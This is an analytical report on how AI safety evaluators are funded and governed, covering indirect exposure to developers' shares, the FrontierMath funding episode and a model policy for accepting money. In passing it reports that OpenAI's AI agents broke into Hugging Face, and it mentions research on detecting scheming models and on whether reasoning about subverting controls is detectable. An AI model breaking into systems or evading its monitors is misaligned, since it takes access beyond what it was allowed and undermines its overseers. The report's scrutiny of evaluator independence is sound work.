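Suppose an evaluator spends $20m a year. A foundation with 60 per cent of its assets in one developer's shares gives $12m. A pooled philanthropic fund that gets 20 per cent of its money from the same developer's staff gives $5m, and a government gives $3m.

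| Source | Grant | Share tied to the developer | Indirect exposure | Loss if the shares halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | $12m | 60% | $7.2m | $3.6m |
| Pooled philanthropic fund | $5m | 20% | $1.0m | $0.5m |
| Government | $3m | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $20m | 41% | $8.2m | $4.1m |

The evaluator's direct exposure is zero, so it can truthfully state that it takes no money from AI companies. Its indirect exposure is $8.2m, or 41 per cent of its budget. If the shares lose half their value, the foundation loses 30 per cent of its assets and the staff have half as much to give. If grants fall in proportion, the evaluator loses $4.1m, about a fifth of its budget.

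Grants may not follow share prices this closely. A foundation can smooth its giving over several years. It can also protect AI safety and cut other causes, or do the reverse. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its founder's philanthropy stopped altogether. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that this ended about $32m a year in AI safety grants. Share prices can also move fast enough to matter. Anthropic lost roughly 40 per cent of its first-day value before the end of November.

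The result is only as accurate as the shares in the middle column, which funders rarely publish. Where a share is unknown, the exposure is best given as a range. If the foundation in the example disclosed only that it held between 30 and 80 per cent of its assets in the developer, the evaluator's exposure would be between $4.6m and $10.6m. Each additional funder in a chain requires another multiplication. If the foundation holds 60 per cent of its assets in the developer, a pooled fund that gets half its money from the foundation is 30 per cent exposed through it.

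In-kind support belongs on a separate line. If the developer also gave the evaluator free model use that would have cost $2m, the evaluator would have $2m of direct exposure, equal to 9 per cent of its total resources, but none of it would appear among its cash grants. Exposure to each developer also needs its own line, because exposure to different developers can bias an assessment in opposite directions. Stan reports that Redwood Research, which runs on a $36m grant from Coefficient Giving, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If the money behind that grant is partly in Anthropic shares, Redwood might be too hard on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

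### Exposure is not control

The 41 per cent in the example measures how far the evaluator's budget moves with the developer's share price, not whether the developer can influence what the evaluator writes. Anthropic, for instance, doesn't decide which grants Moskovitz makes, and an early investor may want things that the company's managers don't. Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose head signed the November statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

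The evaluator's own incentive to protect the developer's share price is also smaller than the 41 per cent suggests. If it publishes a report that cuts the share price by 1 per cent, and its grants fall in proportion, it loses $82,000 of its $20m. If the report instead annoys the foundation's trustees, it could lose $12m. Depending on one funder is therefore a much bigger risk to the evaluator than that funder's investments, and the risk would be the same if the foundation held only government bonds.

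The investments could still do harm. Trustees who own a lot of Anthropic shares may be quicker to take offence at criticism of Anthropic, and a grantee may expect this and soften its wording before anyone complains. The Center for AI Safety is some evidence against this concern, since it published the November statement despite having received nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. But it received that money before the shares became so valuable, and past grants show little about what a group would do if it needed another. Its director has also claimed that other groups stayed silent to protect their funding, which supports the concern.

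### SaferAI and Jaan Tallinn

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that scores AI companies on how well they manage risk. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, it judges twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from aviation and nuclear safety. Anthropic has consistently come first.

According to the newsletter, Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and advises on projects including the rating method. It also says that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. The newsletter made an obvious mistake about Coefficient Giving's totals, so these claims are worth checking against the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant lists and SaferAI's own pages.

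For SaferAI, the exposure calculation gives only an upper limit. If Tallinn supplied 60 per cent of its budget, its exposure through him could be anywhere from almost nothing to 60 per cent, depending on how much of his fortune is in Anthropic. Even an exact figure would not account for the adviser, who provides no grant but may influence how SaferAI awards points.

SaferAI's record doesn't look like that of a captive organisation. The newsletter reports three downgrades of Anthropic, though the scores it gives (2.2, 1.9 and the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5) show only two. A score of 1.7 is low, but a company can benefit from ranking first even with a poor mark. A check for bias would therefore need to cover the gaps between companies as well as the marks, and whether the criteria reward things Anthropic happens to do, such as publishing long safety documents. SaferAI publishes its method,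 so someone with no tie to any developer could rescore a few companies and see whether the order changes.

### The charge against METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators and named METR as an example. Days later Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He wrote that METR depended financially on Anthropic stock that Moskovitz had put into Good Ventures. By his account, the stock made up most of the foundation's portfolio and had risen in value from $500m in early 2025 to more than $7.7bn about sixteen months later. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation.

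A stronger version of the charge would apply even if METR received no money from Good Ventures. If the field's biggest funder gives from a fortune in Anthropic shares, Anthropic's success pays for many of the organisations where METR's staff used to work or might work next. It also enriches the funder most able to rescue METR if it ran short of money. Gyges notes that several prominent METR employees once held prominent roles at Coefficient Giving. Staff in that position might hesitate before publishing something that could ruin Anthropic.

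METR's own account of its funding lists neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. It names the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as its first large institutional funder, along with individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also names foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute, pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

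The public records broadly support METR. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project raised about $38m for Canary, a joint effort by METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, including about $17m for METR. That is more than METR's total income for 2024. Its tax return for that year shows that it received no fees, which contradicts Bass's claim about a payroll if Bass meant it literally.

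Some money leads back to Anthropic's investors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* page, a copy of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's record, shows that Tallinn's 2025 round recommended $120,000 for METR plus a matching pledge of $428,000. The total of $548,000 is about 4 per cent of METR's 2024 income. Only the part of Tallinn's fortune invested in Anthropic counts towards exposure.

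METR also has an older link to Good Ventures. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* page, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25m over two years for the Center in November 2022, when METR's team was still part of it. The Center later made a grant to METR, so a little of this money may have reached METR. But the sum was small, and Open Philanthropy recommended it more than two years before Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit.

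Gyges alleges a larger and more recent link, saying that METR's latest funding includes $10m from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR, but admits to having no proof of one. Open Philanthropy's record of its $10.5m gift to RAND lists a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund for policymakers. METR isn't on that list, but the list is incomplete and the funder made other gifts to RAND. If Gyges is right about the $10m, METR has substantial indirect funding from Coefficient Giving that its funder page doesn't show. METR or RAND could settle this by publishing the grant agreement.

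The critics mostly overlook Jane Street. In September 2025 Anthropic named the firm among the investors in its latest funding round, so donors who work there may be giving away money made partly from Anthropic. The tie may be trivial, because Jane Street makes money from trading in many markets. Schmidt Sciences has a comparable link to Google, because its co-founder, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google. Nobody outside METR can calculate its exposure to AI companies without knowing how much each funder gave, but that exposure is certainly above zero.

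Bass's claim about Good Ventures remains unproven. The foundation's net assets of $7.76bn are close to his $7.7bn figure for the stake, but they date from June 2024, before the couple gave the shares away, so they don't include it. If the foundation did receive a stake now worth $7.7bn, and its other assets have kept their value, the stake would make up about half of its portfolio, which is close to what Bass alleged. That would matter a great deal when assessing the independence of organisations that rely on Coefficient Giving, such as Epoch AI, and much less for METR.

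### What the critics want

Several of the people who made these charges were also campaigning against AI regulation or against the safety field as a whole. Bass describes warnings about AI catastrophe as hysteria that Anthropic pays for, and fears that they will slow American companies until China wins. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety groups to the social media moderators whom the foundation has long accused of censorship. It also objects that METR's head has argued for open borders, which is unrelated to METR's funding. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) ran in the conservative Washington Examiner. The word "allies" in its title can refer to an investor who wants the company to slow down as well as to one who does what the company asks.

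Gyges wants stricter oversight than METR can provide. In Gyges's view, a body that Anthropic can expel at will is no substitute for a government regulator. That objection would apply even if METR had no indirect financial exposure to AI companies.

Anyone can check a critic's claim about a tax return against the return itself, and the critic's motives don't affect whether the claim is true. The defenders have interests too. METR needs donors to believe that it is independent. Anthropic, which announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, needs the public to believe this as well, because findings from an evaluator that people distrust would do little to reassure them about its models.

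## Deciding which money to accept

Much of the field's philanthropy comes from early investors in AI companies, so few AI safety organisations could refuse every donor with ties to such a company. Each has to decide which ties it will tolerate. Some refuse all corporate money, while others sell their services to AI developers at market rates.

### Refusing company money

METR has a rule against accepting donations from frontier developers' staff. It has also taken no company money so far, but does not state this as a rule. It does, however, use free tokens.

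This policy is easy to explain, and METR loses no income if it offends a developer. But METR has to raise nearly everything from donors while competing with developers for staff. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its main workstreams could use about $5m in 2026. The ban on staff donations has since become more expensive, because Anthropic's listing created thousands of wealthy people who understand METR's work and can't give to it.

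The policy fails where a developer can offer something other than money. For example, no company paid for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, but METR's need for good relations with companies still affected it. METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Those comparisons would have been useful to a government or customer choosing between developers.

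The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI and the industry behind it, has a broader rule. Since mid-2022 it has accepted no money from corporate donors. It is funded by foundations, which it names and which generally don't tie their grants to particular projects. The rule also excludes chip makers, cloud providers and companies that merely use AI, so AI Now doesn't have to decide which firms count as AI companies. The rule is easier for AI Now to follow than it would be for an evaluator, because policy research doesn't require early access to unreleased models. But it doesn't exclude foundations whose wealth is in technology shares.

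Refusing company money can also leave an organisation more reliant on a small circle of philanthropists. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that has called on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman, who also led the study of social media research described earlier, argues that many of the members grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. He also points to overlapping careers. The head of one organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Such overlaps suggest that an evaluator with ten donors may have fewer than ten independent sources of money if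 those donors take advice from the same people.

### Charging developers

SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause a biological disaster, asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. It never takes on an assessment if any of the funding depends on the results, and it discloses in every public report whether it received funding. Developers see reports in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove results for being unfavourable.

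With cost recovery, donors don't have to subsidise safety testing for some of the world's richest companies. Disclosing the payment in each report also informs the people who need to know about it. SecureBio still loses some trust, since a sceptic may discount any report that the developer paid for.

The weak point in SecureBio's published rule is that it doesn't define "cost". If the cost of an assessment includes salaries and a share of the rent, a steady client is funding a team that the evaluator might have to lay off if the client left.

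FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches how to make AI systems trustworthy, limits how much it earns from AI companies. The consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency* caps total revenue from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting on their behalf, at 10 per cent of FAR.AI's annual revenue. It charges these clients market rates where practical. It has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It signs nondisclosure agreements and often can't comment on its tests of unreleased models, but it refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on public models.

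The cap limits how much FAR.AI could lose by offending developers, even if every contract looked harmless on its own. It also limits how much paid testing FAR.AI can do, so a developer that needs a large assessment will have to hire another organisation. A cap on revenue may not cover free use of developers' models unless the organisation counts it as revenue.

Epoch AI publishes the names of its paying clients, although it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. In 2026 its clients included OpenAI, for an audit of the data in a mathematics benchmark, and Google DeepMind, for an evaluation on the same benchmark. Epoch AI also sells research to investors. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit into its mission, mainly public research. Before accepting a client, it asks, among other things, whether it will have full editorial independence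 over anything it can publish.

Of the organisations described here, Epoch AI discloses the most about who its clients are. But it doesn't say how much they pay, so readers can't tell how much it depends on OpenAI as a client. It also charges market rates and uses the profits to fund public research, so losing a large client would shrink that research. Charging only enough to recover costs avoids this problem.

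Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that when Anthropic announced it would pay Accenture for embedded evaluators, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's openness about clients followed a damaging mistake. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed under nondisclosure agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems or put them into shared online editors. Most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

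Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms on which OpenAI funded the benchmark. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before OpenAI provided the money and some technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the questions and solutions, except that it would not receive the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

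Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before unveiling its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored just over 25 per cent on FrontierMath, when earlier models had scored less than 2 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI updated its paper that day to thank OpenAI for its support, but still didn't tell readers that OpenAI owned the questions and most of the answers.

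The details came out in January 2025, after a contractor on the project complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing who the funder was or that the funder had access to the data. He also said Epoch AI should have made openness with contributors a "non-negotiable" condition.

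The contract was only partly responsible for the secrecy. Epoch AI later acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI had told some contributors this much, without naming the company, but many never heard it.

Two of the safeguards Besiroglu mentioned were also weaker than they sounded. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Besiroglu also described the holdout set as if it already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said it was still in development. *bruce's Shortform*, a post on another forum, also noted this discrepancy. Glazer believed that OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

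Nothing in the episode shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a company can also benefit from a benchmark by running many experimental versions of a model on the questions and keeping the changes that raise the score. Several commenters on the forum post thought this was the more serious harm, because some contributors may have hoped to help warn the world about dangerous AI and would have refused to help a developer build more capable models. One commenter disagreed, guessing that better public information outweighed any help to OpenAI, but still thought Epoch AI had made a mistake. Either way, the contributors lost the chance to decide for themselves whether to help OpenAI.

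Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements proactively. It also contacted existing contributors individually. It continued to take company money. OpenAI commissioned a further set of harder problems and was still a client in 2026. Some later FrontierMath money came from philanthropy. Schmidt Sciences, for example, funded the pilot of the FrontierMath: Open Problems collection.

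The reforms deal with the secrecy, but they still allow a sponsor to own a benchmark and see the answers, provided that everyone knows. SecureBio's rules are stricter. It keeps some test tasks entirely to itself and compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest, which can reveal whether a developer has had an unfair advantage. It withholds the solutions to other private tasks that it runs for developers, and it forbids firms from training on any of its tests. SecureBio has an extra reason to be strict, since some of its tasks could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but the same precautions would have protected FrontierMath.

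### Grants from the AI Safety Fund

An organisation can also take company money through an intermediary, such as the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund totals just over $10m and began in October 2023. Its money came from the forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropic donors including Jaan Tallinn. In December 2025 the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, including Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio, which had together received more than $5m. The fund chose the 11 from more than 100 proposals.

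A grant funded by several rival developers is safer than a contract with one, because no single company can claim the credit or threaten to withdraw the whole sum. These grants also pay for research and tools, such as Apollo Research's work on detecting models that scheme against their users, rather than for a verdict on a particular company.

The drawback is that the funder chooses the research questions. The fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and it plans to spend its remaining money on narrow technical projects. These subjects are worthwhile, but a researcher who wants to study whether developers should slow down, or whether their safety pledges have any force, would have trouble fitting that work into them.

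The fund has also become less independent of its donors since it started. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, a separate body, the Meridian Institute, was to administer it with help from an advisory committee that included outside experts. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum, which is the companies' own association, has managed the fund directly since then. The December grantees seem to have applied before this change, because the call for proposals had closed in January 2025, when the forum still described the fund as independently administered.

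A recipient can protect itself by writing into the grant agreement that it may publish freely and may return unspent money if the administrator changes. It should also count the grant as developer money. FAR.AI's cap already covers charities that act on behalf of developers. An evaluator that tells the public it takes no money from AI companies would have to change that claim to stay honest if it accepted a grant from this fund.

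### Government money

METR and Epoch AI both take government money. Both have advised the European AI Office, and Epoch AI has also advised the British government's technology department. Neither organisation's funding page sets a limit on how much public money it can take.

Government funding doesn't depend on a developer's sales or share price, and a government can pay for unglamorous work for years. Working for a regulator also gives an evaluator a direct way to influence the rules. However, the evaluator may lose some freedom to publish. Epoch AI prefers projects it can release publicly, but makes exceptions when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

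The greater danger is that political priorities change. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An outside group whose main grant had paid for research on bias in AI systems would have risked losing that funding, however good its work. An election can also bring in ministers who think concerns about AI safety are exaggerated.

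Political pressure is harder to predict than commercial pressure because it can push in either direction. A ministry that wants investment may prefer reassuring findings, while a regulator arguing for a bigger budget may prefer alarming ones. An evaluator that advises a regulator has another conflict if it later assesses companies using methods it helped to write, because it will be reluctant to conclude that those methods don't work. It can reduce these problems by taking money from more than one government, asking for grants that run past the next election and insisting on the right to publish. It should also include governments when it calculates how much of its income comes from a single source.

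### The accountants' limit on fees from one client

Companies pay their own financial auditors, so the accountancy profession has had to decide how much income from one client is too much. Many national accounting bodies follow the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). Its *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) requires an audit firm to act when more than 15 per cent of its total fees come from one "public interest entity", a category that includes listed companies. For other clients, the threshold is 30 per cent in each of five consecutive years. The lower threshold is the better model for AI, because many people who are not the developer's customers or shareholders would rely on an evaluator's report.

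Suppose an evaluator has $8m in revenue, of which one developer pays $1.6m, or 20 per cent. If the code for public interest entities applied, the evaluator would have to take the following steps.

1. In the first year, it would tell those who oversee the developer's management, usually the board, that the share was above 15 per cent. It would also say whether this was likely to continue and what safeguards it was using.
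2. In the second year, it would consider whether a review by a qualified outsider, before it issued its report, could reduce the threat to an acceptable level. If so, it would have to obtain one. It would also have to tell the public that the developer had exceeded 15 per cent for two years, and when this began, unless the developer had already done so.
3. After issuing its report in the fifth consecutive year, it would have to stop assessing the developer.

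The code allows an exception to the last step if there is a compelling public interest in the firm continuing, a regulator or professional body agrees, and an outsider reviews every later report before publication. A lack of suitable alternative firms can count as a compelling reason. In AI this exception could easily become routine, because few organisations can assess a frontier model. AI evaluators also have no professional body with the authority to grant it.

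If its other revenue stayed the same, the evaluator could get back to 15 per cent by cutting the developer's payments to about $1.13m. It could also keep the $1.6m and raise about $2.7m more from other sources. FAR.AI's much tighter cap would allow an organisation of this size only $800,000 from all developers combined.

IESBA's percentage compares a client's fees with the total fees received, so nonprofits that also receive donations have to adapt it. If $5m of the evaluator's $8m revenue came from donations, the developer would be paying 53 per cent of the remaining $3m in fees. Total revenue is a fairer basis for deciding whether the evaluator could survive without the client, but it makes the evaluator look safer than it is if the donations might also disappear. Nonprofits can solve this problem by publishing both percentages.

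The calculation also leaves out free tokens. If the developer gives the evaluator tokens that would cost $1m at list price, the developer's share of the evaluator's total resources depends on how the evaluator values those tokens.

| Basis for valuing the tokens | Value | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $0 | 20% |
| The developer's own cost of supplying them | $0.2m | 22% |
| What the evaluator would spend if it had to pay | $0.5m | 25% |
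| List price | $1.0m | 29% |

List price probably overstates the benefit, because people use more of something when it is free. But outsiders can check the list price, while the middle two figures are guesses that the evaluator or the developer could adjust in its own favour.

Tokens used to test the developer's own models arguably shouldn't count, because an evaluator shouldn't have to pay to test the model it is assessing, just as an auditor doesn't pay to read a client's accounts. Free tokens for the evaluator's other research are more like a gift, which IESBA forbids auditors to accept from a client unless the value is trivial. METR uses its tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, so they fall into both groups. If the evaluator in the example spent $400,000 worth of its tokens on testing the developer's models and counted only the remaining $600,000, the developer's share would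 be 26 per cent.

Tokens matter most for an organisation that takes no fees, because they may be its only material tie to a developer. METR's income in 2024 was $13.6m, so tokens from a single company would reach the 15 per cent threshold if they were worth $2.4m. METR doesn't give the value of its tokens, so readers can't tell how close it is to the threshold.

### A model acceptance policy

The policy below would suit an evaluator that accepts some company money. An evaluator that accepts none would still need most of the policy, because donors, governments and free tokens create similar problems. The limits are matters of judgment, and a new organisation may need a year or two to meet them.

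1. The organisation accepts no payment, bonus or promise of future work that depends on what it finds. A developer pays in full before it sees a draft. Auditors generally expect to be paid before they issue a report for a similar reason, because a client that still owes money has something to bargain with.

2. Cash from all developers, and from bodies acting for them, stays below 10 per cent of annual revenue. Cash and free tokens from any one developer stay below 15 per cent of total resources. If the organisation exceeds either limit, it says so in every report on the developers concerned, has an outsider review those reports before publication, and returns below the limit within two years. If a philanthropist or government provides more than a third of its income, the organisation publishes a plan to find other sources.

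3. The organisation prefers unrestricted money, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute does, but it accepts gifts for a particular purpose that fits its mission. A donor may choose a broad subject, such as biological risks. The donor may not choose which company to examine, which method to use, who does the work or when the results come out.

4. The organisation records free tokens from each developer at list price, and separates those it uses to test that developer's models from those it uses for anything else. For the second kind, the developer gives six months' notice before ending the supply. The organisation budgets for buying replacements, and it accepts no tokens whose terms restrict what it can publish. Early access to unreleased models has no list price, so the organisation describes it in words.

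5. The organisation names every donor and client that provides more than $10,000 a year, and gives the amount. That is the threshold for the list of donors in Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023). Data & Society, a research institute, lets donors stay anonymous to the public but refuses gifts from donors whose identity it doesn't know itself. An evaluator should go further and refuse large gifts from anyone who won't be named publicly. Each report on a developer states what that developer has provided in the past two years. The organisation signs no contract that hides a funder or its access to data from the public or from the people doing the work.

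6. The organisation keeps enough in reserve to replace its largest source of support for a year. If the evaluator in the example lost the developer's $1.6m and also had to buy $1m of tokens, it would need $2.6m, or about four months of its $8m budget. If a foundation gave half of its revenue, it would need $4m.

The organisation should hold its reserve in cash or government bonds. Epoch AI puts part of its funds into semiconductor and AI shares, reasoning that any gains would give it more to spend when its work matters most. This is reasonable for a group that forecasts AI progress, but Epoch AI also evaluates developers' models. Auditors may not own shares in a client, and Anthropic sets the same condition for its evaluators. If the organisation's donors made their money from AI, a fall in AI shares would also shrink the reserve just as the donors had less to give.

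## Legal form, boards and staff

An organisation's leaders can drop a funding policy once it becomes expensive, unless somebody else has the power to stop them. Who has that power depends mostly on the organisation's legal form. Many AI safety organisations start as projects inside an existing charity, known as a fiscal sponsor, and later become a nonprofit with its own board or a public benefit corporation.

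### Who is in charge under each form

| | Sponsored project | Nonprofit with its own board | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the leader | The sponsor | The board | The board, which shareholders elect |
| Who can redirect the work | The sponsor, or donors by ending grants | The board, or donors by ending grants | The board, under pressure from investors and customers |
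| What happens in a sale | The sponsor can transfer the project or sell its assets at a fair price | Nobody owns it, and money from selling its assets stays charitable | Shareholders take the proceeds and the buyer chooses the board |

A sponsored project is the quickest form to set up. FAR.AI spent most of 2022 as a project of the charity Players Philanthropy Fund before incorporating that October, according to *We are committed to transparency*. Usually the project is not a separate legal entity. The sponsor employs its staff and is the party to its contracts, so the sponsor can refuse an agreement with a developer or hold back a report that might attract a lawsuit. US tax law requires the sponsor to keep control of the charitable money, and it therefore can't promise never to intervene. But a developer that wanted to bully a team of five would have to deal with a larger charity and its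 lawyers.

A nonprofit with its own board is the safest default for an evaluator, because no developer can buy it. But a board's legal authority may give it little control if staff or funders can leave. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and a planned sale of employees' shares was in doubt. Within five days Altman returned and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. An evaluator's board could face similar pressure if one foundation supplied half the budget or most of the staff had job offers from developers.

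A public benefit corporation is less likely to depend on a few philanthropists, but its investors usually want a say in big decisions, often through a board seat and a veto over some of them. Its stated public benefit gives limited protection in a sale. In Delaware, holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally approve a merger or remove the benefit from the charter.

### Apollo Research's change of form

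Apollo Research has used two of these forms. It began in 2023 as a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a research charity. Donors gave to Rethink Priorities, which, according to Apollo's donation page, passed on the full amount. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It said that demand for its research and testing was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo had raised the possibility of this change publicly in 2023 and had told the foundations that supported it.

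Donors had paid for intellectual property that would now belong to a company with shareholders, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value it and bought it from the nonprofit at that price. This is the right procedure, but the announcement doesn't give the price, so outsiders can't judge whether the nonprofit got a good deal. The nonprofit is to spend its remaining money on its original mission, for example by supporting other work on evaluations.

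The new company raised its first investment from ten named funds and individuals, led by the venture fund 50Y. None of the ten is a frontier developer. The announcement doesn't give the size of their stakes or say whether they also own shares in companies that Apollo tests.

To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Mission directors hold one of the three current seats, and would hold one of five or two of six if the board grew. Apollo's announcement doesn't say who appoints or removes them, or whether they have a veto. Without one, the other directors could outvote them on every decision. The announcement also doesn't say who can dismiss the chief executive or what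 would happen if a developer offered to buy the company.

Luthien, another group that is becoming a public benefit corporation, relies more on its founders. Their shares carry seven times the usual votes. If all other shares carry one vote each, the founders keep a majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects Luthien against investors, but not if the founders want to sell. Its charter also allows a separate body to elect a director to guard the mission, but Luthien has postponed that appointment without setting a deadline.

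Apollo also has a product to sell, Watcher, which lets a company's security team block or review what its AI coding agents do (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Apollo said in January that it would prioritise companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, which could include the developers it evaluates. In November it announced a pilot in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether reasoning relevant to a model subverting its controls would be detectable (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

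If the team finds that such reasoning would go unnoticed at OpenAI, that finding could help sell Watcher. If OpenAI were a Watcher customer, Apollo might have to judge safeguards that include its own product. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* promises two public reports from the pilot, and each should state whether OpenAI uses Watcher.

Apollo's published conflict rules predate both its product, Watcher, and its change of legal form. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks for fair market pay but refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. Apollo also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, apart from the evaluation contracts themselves. A product sale is neither a grant nor an investment, so this rule doesn't clearly cover sales of Watcher. The rule also doesn't seem to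 cover developers' money that arrives through an intermediary, since the AI Safety Fund named Apollo as a grantee the month after the rules were published.

An evaluator that wants investors could close most of these gaps in its charter. It could let mission directors veto any sale of the company to a developer and any dismissal of the head of evaluations. It could also cap product sales to the companies it tests, as FAR.AI caps its consulting revenue, or refuse such sales.

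### A procedure for conflicts of interest

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers charities a sample conflict-of-interest policy. It is mainly meant to stop insiders from enriching themselves, for example when a director's own firm sells services to the charity. The policy covers the financial interests of directors, principal officers and members of board committees, including interests held through family. It does not cover researchers who test AI models, or friendships with people at the companies that develop them.

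An evaluator can keep the IRS's method for making decisions and apply it to more people and more kinds of ties.

1. On joining, and every year afterwards, each director, adviser, manager and researcher declares any shares, past jobs, job talks, consulting work, family ties and close friendships that involve an AI developer. They report changes within a week. The IRS sample asks only for a yearly signature confirming that the person has read the policy and will follow it, which would reveal nothing about what they own.

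2. Someone who doesn't run assessments keeps the declarations in a register. Before each assessment, that person checks the proposed team for ties to the developer and to its main competitors.

3. People without the conflict decide what to do about it. Under the IRS sample, the person concerned explains the facts and then leaves while the remaining directors discuss the matter and vote. In an evaluator, the chief executive can decide cases that involve staff, and the board decides those that involve the chief executive. If most directors share the same tie, they ask an outsider to decide.

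4. A recused person does no work on the assessment, sees no drafts and has no say in its scope, staffing or wording. Apollo Research recuses anyone who has a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. A recused manager should also hand over supervision of the team, because the team will otherwise still depend on that manager for pay and promotion.

5. The minutes record who disclosed a tie, who was present, which alternatives they discussed and how they voted, as the IRS sample requires. If someone later questions the assessment, the organisation can show how it handled the problem at the time.

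6. The published report lists the ties that remain. METR and SecureBio both promise to disclose conflicts in their reports. A good disclosure explains what part the person played and what the organisation did about the tie. "One of our eight evaluators worked for the developer until March and did not help to write the conclusions" is much more useful than "some of our staff have ties to the industry".

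7. Staff can take a concern directly to the board. FAR.AI lets employees do this if going to their supervisor or the chief executive would be inappropriate, and it can dismiss anyone who retaliates. Its policy covers illegal and dishonest conduct. An evaluator should add pressure to soften a finding, which may be neither.

US charities report on Form 990, which is public, whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether their leaders must declare their interests every year, and how they enforce the policy. The answers don't show whether researchers have to declare anything.

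### Shares, and the debate over equity

A researcher who moves from a developer to an evaluator may still own shares in the developer. If those shares are worth $3m and the researcher earns $300,000 a year, a report that reduced the share price by 10 per cent would cost them the equivalent of a year's salary.

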